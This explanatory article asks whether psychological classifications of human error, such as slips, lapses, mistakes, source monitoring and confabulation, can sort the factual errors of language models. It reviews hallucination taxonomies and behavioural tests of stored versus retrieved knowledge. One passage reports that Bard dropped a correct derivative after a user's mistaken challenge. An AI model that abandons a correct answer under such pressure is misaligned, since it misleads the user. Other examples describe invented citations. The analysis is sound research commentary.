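# Can the science of human error classify how language models get facts wrong?

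## How psychologists sort human errors, and how a language model recalls a fact

Large language models, the computer programs behind well-known products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text that is sometimes false. A factual error is a false statement by a model about the world or about material someone gave it. Strictly, a hallucination is a factual error stated with no sign of doubt, though many researchers use the word for any factual error. People who study accidents and memory have long sorted human errors by cause, because someone who never learned a fact needs different help from someone who learned it but cannot recall it. Researchers have now tried to sort language models' errors in the same way, partly in the hope that knowing the cause of a false statement will help engineers decide which repair to try.

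A language model might complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* and explain the error by association. Obama and Chicago appear together so often in the training text that the model gives Chicago even when the sentence calls for his birthplace. This would be a conflation, an answer that belongs to a related person, thing or condition. The same wrong answer could also have other causes. If the model never stored the birthplace, the error is missing knowledge, or an encoding failure. If it stored Honolulu and would produce it when the sentence was worded differently, the error is a retrieval failure. If it had no basis for any city and produced one because the sentence needed one, the error is a fabrication. Fabrication seems unlikely for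 someone as famous as Obama, but Cheang and colleagues pair him with Brenda Johnston, about whom a model may hold no information and whose birthplace it may still give as Portland.

Nothing in the word "Chicago" tells a reader which of these happened. Yet the repairs differ: supply the missing fact, reword the question, train the model to keep two facts about Obama apart, or let it decline to answer. (People have the same trouble with each other. Cheang and colleagues give "studied in the city of Chicago" as the true counterpart of the false birthplace, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts; in Chicago he taught. The printed sentence does not show whether they misremembered or never knew.)

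### Wrong actions and wrong plans

The best-known classification of human error starts from what the person meant to do. It grew out of work by the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason in the early 1980s. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sets it out as a series of questions. The first is whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. The next is whether the action went as planned. If not, the error was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but still missed its goal, the plan was wrong and the error was a mistake.

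*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) credits Norman with the distinction between slips and lapses. A slip is an error in carrying out an action, such as hitting the wrong key. One of Reason's informants made a slip when he put down the telephone, got up to greet some visitors and held out his hand, saying "Smith speaking". A lapse is a mental error, usually a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter. A family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis has made a mistake rather than a slip or a lapse, because the doctor carried out the examination as intended.

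Jens Rasmussen's three levels came from a different direction. In 1974 he and a colleague, Jensen, observed highly experienced electricians looking for faults. Much of the time the electricians were simply exercising a skill, such as handling a voltmeter. When that was not enough they applied rules they had picked up over the years, of the type "first check that it is plugged in". When no rule fitted, they had to reason from what they knew about the device and about electronics in general. Errors can occur at each level. Skill-based errors are slips and lapses under another name, and the other two levels divide mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. Reason illustrates the combined scheme with four errors over medication:

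| Error | Level | Reason's example | Remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Skill-based | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 | A form that rejects unusual doses; a second reader |
| Lapse | Skill-based | A nurse gives a dose late | A list or an alarm |
| Mistake | Rule-based | A physician applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease | Correct the rule, or mark the cases it does not cover |
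| Mistake | Knowledge-based | A junior doctor does not know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose | Teaching, or a reference book within reach |

The last column lists remedies that the definitions suggest, not results of trials. These remedies show why the distinctions are useful, since more teaching would not help the physician who misplaced a decimal point and an alarm would not help the junior doctor. A companion paper, *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), turns this into a test for any classification of errors: its categories should differ in how often they occur, how easily people detect them or what people should do about them, and a distinction that doesn't change what anyone does needs some other justification.

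There is evidence that the kinds of error do differ. Panko describes a 1984 study by Allwood, who followed students as they solved mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. Six in ten were execution errors, such as miscalculations, and the students caught 83% of those themselves. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them. As a result, skipped steps accounted for 29% of the errors left in the finished work, the same share as execution errors.

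Allwood could only find this out by watching. Norman, Reason and Rasmussen were also trying to explain thinking and action, and Panko doubts that anyone can apply their categories to a finished spreadsheet without much more justification. A wrong formula looks the same whether its author misapplied a rule or was reasoning from scratch. Panko therefore wants independent raters to classify the same errors and agree, ideally at least 90% of the time, though 70% may be enough for an exploratory study. Reason similarly argues that an error's outward form, such as an omission, gives little clue to the underlying process. Someone may leave out a step because it was missing from the plan, because they forgot the intention before it was time to act, or because the action dropped out during execution. In any of these cases, they may also have missed the omission when checking their progress. A chatbot's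 false sentence is also a finished product, so the same difficulty applies.

Reason proposes one principle that covers nearly all errors, which he calls under-specification. When something needed for the right response is missing (attention, a memory, a clear signal), the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. He demonstrates this with a children's game in which one player asks another what tree an acorn comes from, what noise a frog makes, what you call a funny story and what another name for a cape is, and then asks for the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk" because the earlier answers (oak, croak, joke, cloak) prime the rhyme, the correct word "albumin" is rare, and "yolk" is strongly associated with "egg". About 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982, for example, a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker under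 a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace also fits Reason's description, since it is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, but this doesn't show that language models and people make such errors by the same mechanism.

Some causes of error are conditions rather than kinds of error. Engineers who estimate how reliably people will operate a nuclear plant call these conditions performance shaping factors. They include time pressure, fatigue, noise and poor instructions. According to Reason, fatigue or fear makes an error more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Panko adds haste and an overloaded memory to the list. Haste may make one person mistype and another choose a bad plan, so it doesn't determine the type of error. Knowing the condition can still help identify the best remedy.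 British railway researchers found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed red signals. The likely cause was the position and visibility of those signals rather than a class of careless drivers. Accident investigators record such conditions alongside errors, for instance with the coding system HFACS.

### Storing a memory, finding it, and knowing where it came from

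The other half of the vocabulary comes from memory research. Psychologists commonly divide the making of a memory into encoding, which takes information in, consolidation, which makes it last, and retrieval, which brings it back. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023), a review, uses this division. Errors occur at each stage. Reason observes that we often fail to encode the name of a person we have just met, because it arrives with a lot of other new information and we don't attend to it. When we introduce an old acquaintance and can't recall their name, the name is in memory but we fail to retrieve it.

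When someone later remembers a forgotten word, that is evidence that it was in memory all along. Reason and his colleagues studied tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people are sure they know a word but cannot produce it. These states ended in three equally common ways: a deliberate search succeeded, usually after many attempts; the word came to mind during a routine task; or people recognised it in a newspaper or on television. A better cue or a second attempt can thus repair a retrieval failure, but neither can recover something that was never stored.

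A person may also recall something accurately but be wrong about where it came from. The standard account of this error is the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 1993. As Johnson and Mitchell summarise it in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, a memory carries no label that marks it as something seen, heard, read, imagined or dreamt, so people work out the source from the memory's features. Memories of real events tend to have more detail of sight, place and time than memories of imagined events, which tend to hold more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming the image. People therefore judge a vivid, detailed memory to be of something they saw.

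People usually judge the source of a memory quickly. When more is at stake, they may check more slowly. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at the party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. Both methods can fail because memories from different sources can have similar features. Some dreams, for instance, are more vivid than some waking events. Errors increase when the possible sources resemble each other, when the person is distracted during the event or while judging the memory, when there is little time, and when the person needs little evidence to accept a memory as real. Several of these conditions would also count as performance shaping factors. On Johnson and Mitchell's account, the same mechanisms produce both accurate and inaccurate judgements of source.

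Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what a person perceived from what they thought or imagined. Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term in 1981, before the wider framework existed. In a typical failure, people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" in a word list often remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening and later mistook the thought for a spoken word. People also remember hearing that a man *broke* a glass pitcher when the sentence said he *dropped* it. In an experiment by Brewer and Treyens, volunteers who had waited briefly in an office recalled seeing books, although there were none, and forgot a skull that was in the room.

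Confabulation, a related error studied in medicine, is a false memory that a patient offers with no intent to deceive. Sergei Korsakoff first described it, in people with amnesia. Doctors now distinguish two forms. Provoked confabulation comes in reply to a question and seems to fill a gap in memory; in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer called it confabulation of embarrassment. Spontaneous confabulation comes unprompted and can be dream-like. Provoked confabulations also occur in healthy people, and experimenters can force them by refusing to accept "I don't know".

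The brain damage behind confabulation remains unclear. Caetano and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of confabulating patients had damage to the prefrontal cortex, but also reports of patients who confabulated without it. According to the same review, patients often fill gaps in memory with pieces of real memories placed at the wrong time. This type of clinical confabulation is closer to conflation than to fabrication, although AI researchers who borrow the word often mean pure invention.

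### How a model produces a fact

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that the token comes next, P(next token | all tokens so far). Software picks a token and adds it to the end, and the model computes again. The model's context is the text it can read at that moment, including its own earlier replies.

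The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm goes through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. If the text often continues "Obama was born in" with "Honolulu", the model stores the birthplace as a by-product of learning to predict the text. Information stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the context. How much parametric knowledge a model has about a person depends heavily on how much people have written about that person. Cheang and colleagues gave two small open models short factual sentences to complete and used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for fame. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B got 5% right for the least-viewed subjects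 and 52% for the most-viewed.

Between the prompt and the answer lies a chain of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers (a vector) at every token's position. Mor Geva and colleagues traced in 2023 how a fact travels through them, and Cheang and colleagues restate the result as three steps. For "Barack Obama was born in the city of" it goes like this:

1. The early layers enrich the vector at the subject's name. At first it represents little more than the name itself. A few layers later it also encodes attributes of the man, which may include both Honolulu and Chicago.
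2. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on another, carries this information to the last position, here the word "of". It gives each token of the name a weight, transforms the token's vector accordingly and adds the result to the vector at the end.
3. The upper layers read out the attribute that the sentence calls for, and "Honolulu" gets the highest probability.

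Researchers test this account by interfering with the model's computation. They corrupt the vector at the name, or block attention from the name to the last position over a few layers at a time, and measure how far the probabilities for the next token shift. If the shift is large, the prediction depended on that component. In LLaMA-3-8B, the correct answers depended on all three components. This is good evidence for the account when small models complete short fill-in-the-blank sentences. The experiments of Cheang and colleagues don't cover the harder cases of long answers and models that write out their reasoning first.

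When these steps are compared with human memory, the words "storage" and "retrieval" take on a fairly literal meaning. The weights may hold nothing useful about Brenda Johnston, which leaves the first step little to work with. They may hold the right city, but the later steps fail to retrieve it. Or the model may output a strongly associated city at the end. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't label facts with the documents they came from, which resembles how the source monitoring framework describes human memories.

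### Learning to answer, and learning not to

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant that answers questions by training it further on sample conversations and with rewards for good replies. This post-training can also teach abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Abstention needs teaching because some city will always be the most likely one for Brenda Johnston, so training has to make "I don't know" a probable continuation where it is appropriate. One method is refusal tuning. In Cheang and colleagues' version, the model trained on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, with refusals as the new answers, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged.

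How readily a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose its best guess has probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns *p* on average, so it scores higher than abstaining however small *p* is. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and scores higher than abstaining only when *p* exceeds one half. How readily a developer's models abstain can change even from one version to the next. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

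On hard questions, current models are still wrong fairly often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In its autumn 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with roughly 59% right and only 5% wrong, because it declined to answer far more often. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were leading on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test is harder than ordinary use, since Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put everyday and civic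 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated figures as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

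## Proposals to apply human error categories to language models

Most researchers call nearly all of these false answers hallucinations. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, want to drop the word because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive anything. They propose replacing it with six terms from psychology, hoping that this will help match each kind of error to its own remedy.

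| Term | In people | Proposed counterpart in a model | Fix inferred for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source amnesia | Remembering a fact but not where it came from | The model cannot trace information to its source | Better attribution; software that rates the reliability of sources |
| Suggestibility | Outside suggestions add false details to a memory | A false or leading prompt brings false information into the reply | The same |
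| Availability heuristic | Judging by what comes to mind most easily | The model draws heavily on what its training text repeats | None of its own |
| Recency effect | Giving more weight to what came last | Training on human ratings favours recent replies that pleased users | None of its own |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort from conflicting beliefs | Conflicts in the training text persist after training | Begin a reply with more randomness and reduce it along the way |
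| Confabulation | A false memory offered with no intent to deceive | A confident but misleading reply that fits the request | None of its own |

The proposed fixes come from metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. People avoid some errors by asking themselves where they got a belief, so Berberette and colleagues suggest that developers build a similar check into models and also have models review their own output. They tested none of this. They illustrate each category with a chat or a borrowed example. They also cite two earlier studies in which self-review or self-questioning reduced hallucinations, though neither study used the six terms. The scheme is meant to match fixes to errors, but half of its terms have no fix of their own.

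Some of the examples also fit their terms better than others. To illustrate source amnesia, Berberette and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and cite a source. The model cited and summarized a paper that does not exist. "Amnesia" implies that the model once had the source and lost it, but it may never have had one, since a general description of detritivores need not come from a single source. "Fabrication" is a more accurate term for the invented paper.

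Suggestibility is easier to test because an experimenter can remove the suggestion and see whether the error disappears. Google's Bard correctly worked out twice the derivative of 3*x*², which is 12*x*, but gave a wrong answer after the user suggested that this was wrong and gave a bad reason. A suggestion can distort a person's memory, but Bard's weights stayed the same, and a new conversation would start without the suggestion. A leading question is also closer to a performance shaping factor than to a type of error, since it could make several types of error more likely.

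The availability heuristic resembles Reason's principle that people fall back on frequent and familiar responses, and it fits the error of naming "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace quite well. Developers could also measure and change how often their training text pairs two things. The paper's example is weaker. GPT-3 called a nurse "she" and a plastic surgeon "he" when the prompts did not specify their sex, which is a stereotype but not necessarily a false statement.

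The two remaining biases are harder to defend. The recency effect is people's tendency to recall the last items on a list better. The closest equivalent in a language model would be giving too much weight to the end of a long context. Berberette and colleagues instead apply the term to training on human ratings, and suggest that it may explain why GPT-4 correctly called 17,077 a prime number in March 2023 but denied it in June. They admit that outsiders cannot determine the cause. For cognitive dissonance, they show LLaMA-2 describing pit bulls as both easy and difficult to train. Dissonance often leads people to give up one of the conflicting beliefs, but LLaMA-2 left both statements in its reply, so the example shows only a contradiction, which a reader can see without the psychological term.

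Confabulation is the broadest category and covers much of what the others miss. In the example, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that the original paper on YOLOv4, an object-detection program, did not give its loss function, the formula that scores the program's errors during training. Berberette and colleagues point out that the paper dates from 2020, so ChatGPT's training had covered it. If so, the fact may have been in the weights, and the error may have been a retrieval failure. ChatGPT also reported a gap that did not exist, rather than filling one as confabulating patients often do.

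Other researchers use "confabulation" differently. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) had already proposed it as a general replacement for "hallucination". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for almost the opposite, an answer that stays wrong no matter how the model is run. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model does hold the relevant information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "confabulation" alone whether asking the model again might help.

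*I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) sorts human and machine errors into sensory, cognitive, factual and contextual types, and notes that the sensory type doesn't directly apply to text-only models. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) starts from Reason's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors but replaces them with layers of knowledge, reasoning and complexity, because AI systems don't necessarily share the structure of human thought.

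### Sorting errors by what they contradict

Computer scientists more often compare the output with a reference to see what it contradicts. The standard terms come from work on automatic translation and summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material from the source document, as when a summary wrongly calls someone a "former London mayor" using words found in the document. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, and may be true. These early definitions give some indication of where the wrong words came from, but later researchers usually define intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source and extrinsic ones as impossible to verify from it.

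Assistants often answer without any document, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use a different pair of categories, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality hallucinations conflict with facts about the world or cannot be verified against them. Their examples include the claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone and that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the reply's own logic. For example, a model might summarise a passage that puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region but write "mountain ranges" instead. Huang and colleagues list causes separately, under training data, training methods and the way the model generates its reply, and group remedies by cause. A 2026 survey, *Reliable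 and Responsible Foundation Models*, still uses factuality and faithfulness as its two main types.

Different schemes can classify the same error differently. The Parisian tiger is a factuality hallucination in Huang and colleagues' survey but an extrinsic one in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines an extrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 doesn't hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even if the question is asked after the 2024 Paris games, because the false answer matches what the model learned. If the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document,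 "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

*HalluLens* comes closest to sorting errors by cause, because it separates errors that come from outdated training data from replies that the data never supported. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since declining to answer prevents an invented reply without teaching the model anything, while a search for current documents can update an old fact. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues ask about Wikipedia articles, which they assume the developers used, and about things that don't exist, which the training data cannot cover. An error on a Wikipedia question still doesn't show whether the model failed to store the fact or failed to retrieve it.

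Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring the schemes together. They ask evaluators to name a reference world *W*, such as a document, a database or the facts of the real world, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. A function *T* then marks each claim as true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in a reply *y* to an input *x*, then

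*y* is a hallucination if and only if some claim *c* in *C*(*y*) has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false, given *W* and *P*.

Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if *W* is the passage, but not if *W* is the real world. The definition makes such disagreements easy to settle. It also leaves out how the model produced *y*, so it classifies "Chicago" the same way whatever caused it.

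*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the categories of factuality and faithfulness mix up the source of an error with the standard for judging it. Yet its own extrinsic category includes both invented facts and failures to retrieve knowledge the model seems to have. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) defines a "factual error" as a failure "to retrieve or generate accurate information", which covers nearly every cause.

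### Looking for a slip and a memory of sources

Unlike the output-based schemes, Reason's categories require a plan. In his definition, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an error occurs when a planned sequence of activities misses its goal for reasons other than chance. Success by luck doesn't count as correct performance either. If a golfer slices a ball and it bounces off a tree onto the green, the shot was still bad. By the same reasoning, a model that correctly guesses "Honolulu" with no basis has done the same thing it does when it fabricates an answer, even though a benchmark gives it a point.

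A model could make a slip only if it also had something like an intention. The user's instruction doesn't work well as a substitute. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that the capital is Paris. The answer isn't what the user intended, but it doesn't show that the model had set out to translate the question.

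Written working is a better substitute. In another of their examples, a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly gets to 2*x* = 8, divides both sides by 2 and writes *x* = 3. The earlier lines can serve as the plan, and the last line clearly departs from it. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a model's written steps may not accurately describe the computation behind its answer.

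The closest equivalent of a slip may occur after the model has finished computing. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.90 to the right answer, "Honolulu", and 0.05 to "Chicago", but the software, which chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, prints "Chicago". Always choosing the most probable token would prevent this error. If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.35, the same output would suggest weak knowledge rather than bad execution, so researchers need the probabilities, or many repeated answers, to tell the two apart. They can also look for a right answer inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

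Lapses raise a similar difficulty. A model may ignore a request from the start of a long conversation, much as a person forgets to post a letter. But if the request is still in the context, the model hasn't lost it, and the request had too little influence on the response. The category of mistakes is easier to apply to models, because a model that lacks knowledge is fairly close to Reason's junior doctor, who never learned to adjust the dose.

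Source monitoring depends on cues about where information came from. A model's weights hold no obvious cues of this kind, because training on many documents has adjusted the same weights. Whether any usable trace of the origin survives is an empirical question. The context offers much better cues because it keeps the words in order, often with markers that show whether the user or the model wrote them.

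In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to judge whether they had been given a word or had produced it themselves. They were almost always right about their own words, because these were still in the context and the models could look them up. For words they had been given, the strongest predictor of failure was not having reproduced the word correctly in the first place. When the word had been reproduced correctly, even the lowest-scoring model with a reliable estimate was expected to get about 91% of the judgements right. This is evidence that models can look up origins in the context, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether a fact came from the context or from the weights. If a document and the weights both contain Obama's birthplace, finding it in the document doesn't reveal which of them produced the answer.

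### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers object to using any psychological terms, because such terms encourage people to imagine a mind behind the text. Freire and colleagues review several alternatives. Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user instead of the model. Hicks, Humphries and Slater choose "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for its truth. "Confabulation" avoids the suggestion that a model perceives things, but *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that the term is also an anthropomorphic analogy.

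These terms can mislead anyone choosing a repair because they can imply a false cause. "Amnesia" suggests that a memory was lost and that a reminder could help, but a reminder would not help a model that never stored the source. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and machine confabulation are similar mainly in behaviour, since both fill gaps and keep a story coherent, but that their mechanisms are fundamentally different. Remedies that act on the human mechanism may therefore have no effect on a model.

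Freire and colleagues would still allow psychological terms as shorthand if writers state the terms' scope explicitly and distinguish comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities. "Retrieval failure" can meet this condition because its definition concerns stored facts and prompts, not what the model experiences. "Source amnesia" would need a similar definition and a way to establish that the model had the source to begin with.

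A more basic objection is that there may be no distinct kinds of error to find. A language model computes the next token in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false, so on this view it makes little sense to sort the false sentences by cause. The term "bullshit" fits this view because it applies to the true sentences too.

Reason believed much the same about people, but he still classified their errors. University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, quotes his 1990 statement that recurrent errors originate in "fundamentally useful psychological processes". It also quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1905 that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources". In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason compares errors to the debit side of an account that is well in credit. Automatic habits make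 skilled action possible but also cause slips. Limited attention keeps action coherent but leaves people open to overload. These errors have different causes and call for different precautions, even though none of them comes from a separate mental faculty that produces errors.

Reason's view counters the claim that a single process rules out distinct causes. The steps in a model's recall of a fact might also fail separately, so its errors could have distinct causes. This doesn't establish that they do, or that the causes match those of human errors. Reason's principle of under-specification is grounds for caution, since different failures can all lead to the same frequent and familiar answer.

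In his work on accidents, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called the visible forms of wrong actions phenotypes and their causes genotypes, borrowing biologists' words for an organism's appearance and its genes. Bolton (2017) lists some of the phenotypes, such as starting an action too early or too late. An operator may open a valve too early because of a misread clock, a bad instruction or a wrong idea of how the plant works, so the phenotype alone does not identify the cause.

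Berberette and colleagues' first example shows how easily people can confuse an error's phenotype (its visible form) with its genotype (its cause). They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for twice the derivative of 3*x*² and got 12 instead of 12*x*. They conclude that it misread "two times" and used the second derivative, 6, which it then doubled. But dropping the *x* from 12*x* would also give 12. The answer therefore fits both a misunderstanding and a slip, which call for different repairs. Output-based schemes describe phenotypes, and most aren't meant to do more. Psychological terms also describe the genotype, so they need evidence about it.

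### Three tests for a category

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) separate four things that discussions of model errors often conflate: individual failures, the labels researchers give them, the underlying causes that nobody observes directly, and the repairs. A large catalogue of labels may match the causes poorly, and Arbuzov and colleagues note that no one has independently measured how well existing labels match them. The links between these four suggest three tests.

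Different assessors with the same evidence should assign an error to the same category, and records of deployed systems offer some data on whether they do. Assessors can disagree even about the visible form of an error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists checked answers about their own papers. One scientist recognised that an answer had the order of some equipment tests wrong, where a model developer saw only missing detail. The paper's final scheme has 20 patterns of error in seven categories, and experts can look for all of them in the answer itself. To assign a category such as "retrieval failure", an assessor also needs to know how the model responds to other prompts.

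A proposed cause can be tested by changing it and seeing whether the error changes. If availability explains the wrong answer "Chicago", then training a model on text that links Obama with Chicago less often should make that error rarer. If suggestibility explains Bard's wrong derivative, then removing the user's challenge should restore the right one. The intervention should also reduce the error in question more than others, because an equal reduction in all errors doesn't show that any particular label has identified a cause.

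One test of an error category is whether it predicts which fix works. Researchers should label each error before trying any repairs, then include repairs meant for other categories. If rewording the question helps equally with supposed retrieval failures and all other errors, the label doesn't help anyone choose a repair. A successful repair also doesn't prove what caused the error. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. Similarly, a calculator helps both a person who never learned long division and one who forgot to carry a digit, so an engineer who can give a model such a tool may not need to know why it made the error.

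## Behavioural tests of whether a model has the fact it failed to give

A model that has stored Obama's birthplace should give it at least sometimes, for example after a paragraph of his biography. Researchers can therefore look for retrieval failures by asking for the same fact many times and in different ways. They need only the model's answers, so the method works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

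### Asking one question thirty times

The simplest test repeats the question word for word, since a model may answer differently each time. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, put trivia questions to four small open models, collected 30 answers to each and sorted the results by how the answers varied:

| Type | Pattern over 30 answers |
| --- | --- |
| A: refuses to answer | The model declines at least half the time |
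| B: consistently correct | At least half the answers are right |
| C: consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer; the right one never appears (C1) or appears at least once (C2) |
| D: two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, at similar rates |
| E: many answers | More than ten different answers; the right one never appears (E1) or appears at least once (E2) |

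These types covered 96% of one model's errors. Type B is included because a model that usually answers correctly can still be wrong on a particular try. Asking again would fix most of those errors. In C2, D and E2, the right answer appears at least once, which suggests that the model has some knowledge of it. But a model that gives a dozen different years for an event may give the right one by luck.

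Type C1 is the hardest to interpret. A model that answers "Chicago" 30 times may never have stored "Honolulu", or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it each time. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes examples of the second case, in which models consistently score the right answer above wrong ones but are very unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts. Repeating a question can therefore show that a model has access to a fact, but not that the fact is missing.

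### Ten questions about one fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel vary the question instead. They want to separate errors caused by missing knowledge (empty shelves) from errors caused by retrieval failures (lost keys). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

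Every fact links a subject, which comes first in the article, to an object, which comes later. For example, one article says that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions are priming tasks, in which the model reads the article up to just before Paterson's name, typically about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. Another four questions come without the article. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions that ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds like something a person might type. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the four asked without the article.

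Calderon and colleagues used a pipeline built on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to choose the facts, write the questions, and screen out answers that were easy to guess and questions with more than one right answer. They put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI eight times, with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a model can produce before it answers. This produced about 4.5 million answers, which Gemini-2.5-Pro graded. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98% of a sample.

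The grade of a question *q* is the share of right answers among those that the grader could call right or wrong:

*g*(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two priming tasks. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four questions that come without the article. Calderon and colleagues test encoding only without thinking, since a model that thinks might work the answer out from other facts. With invented counts, the fact about Love and Money could come out like this:

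| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the article | 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 unclear: 0.33 | Not used |
| Article, then a question | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 | Not used |
| Direct, article's wording | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 | 8 right: 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 right, 3 wrong: 0.63 | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 |
| Reverse, article's wording | 3 right, 5 wrong: 0.38 | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 |
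| Reverse, everyday wording | 5 right, 3 wrong: 0.63 | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 |

The model encodes this fact, because the second priming task scores 0.88. Without thinking it doesn't know the fact, because one reverse question scores only 0.38. With thinking all four questions pass. The fact therefore has the profile "recall with thinking", one of five that Calderon and colleagues define. The percentages below are each model's share of facts with that profile:

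| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
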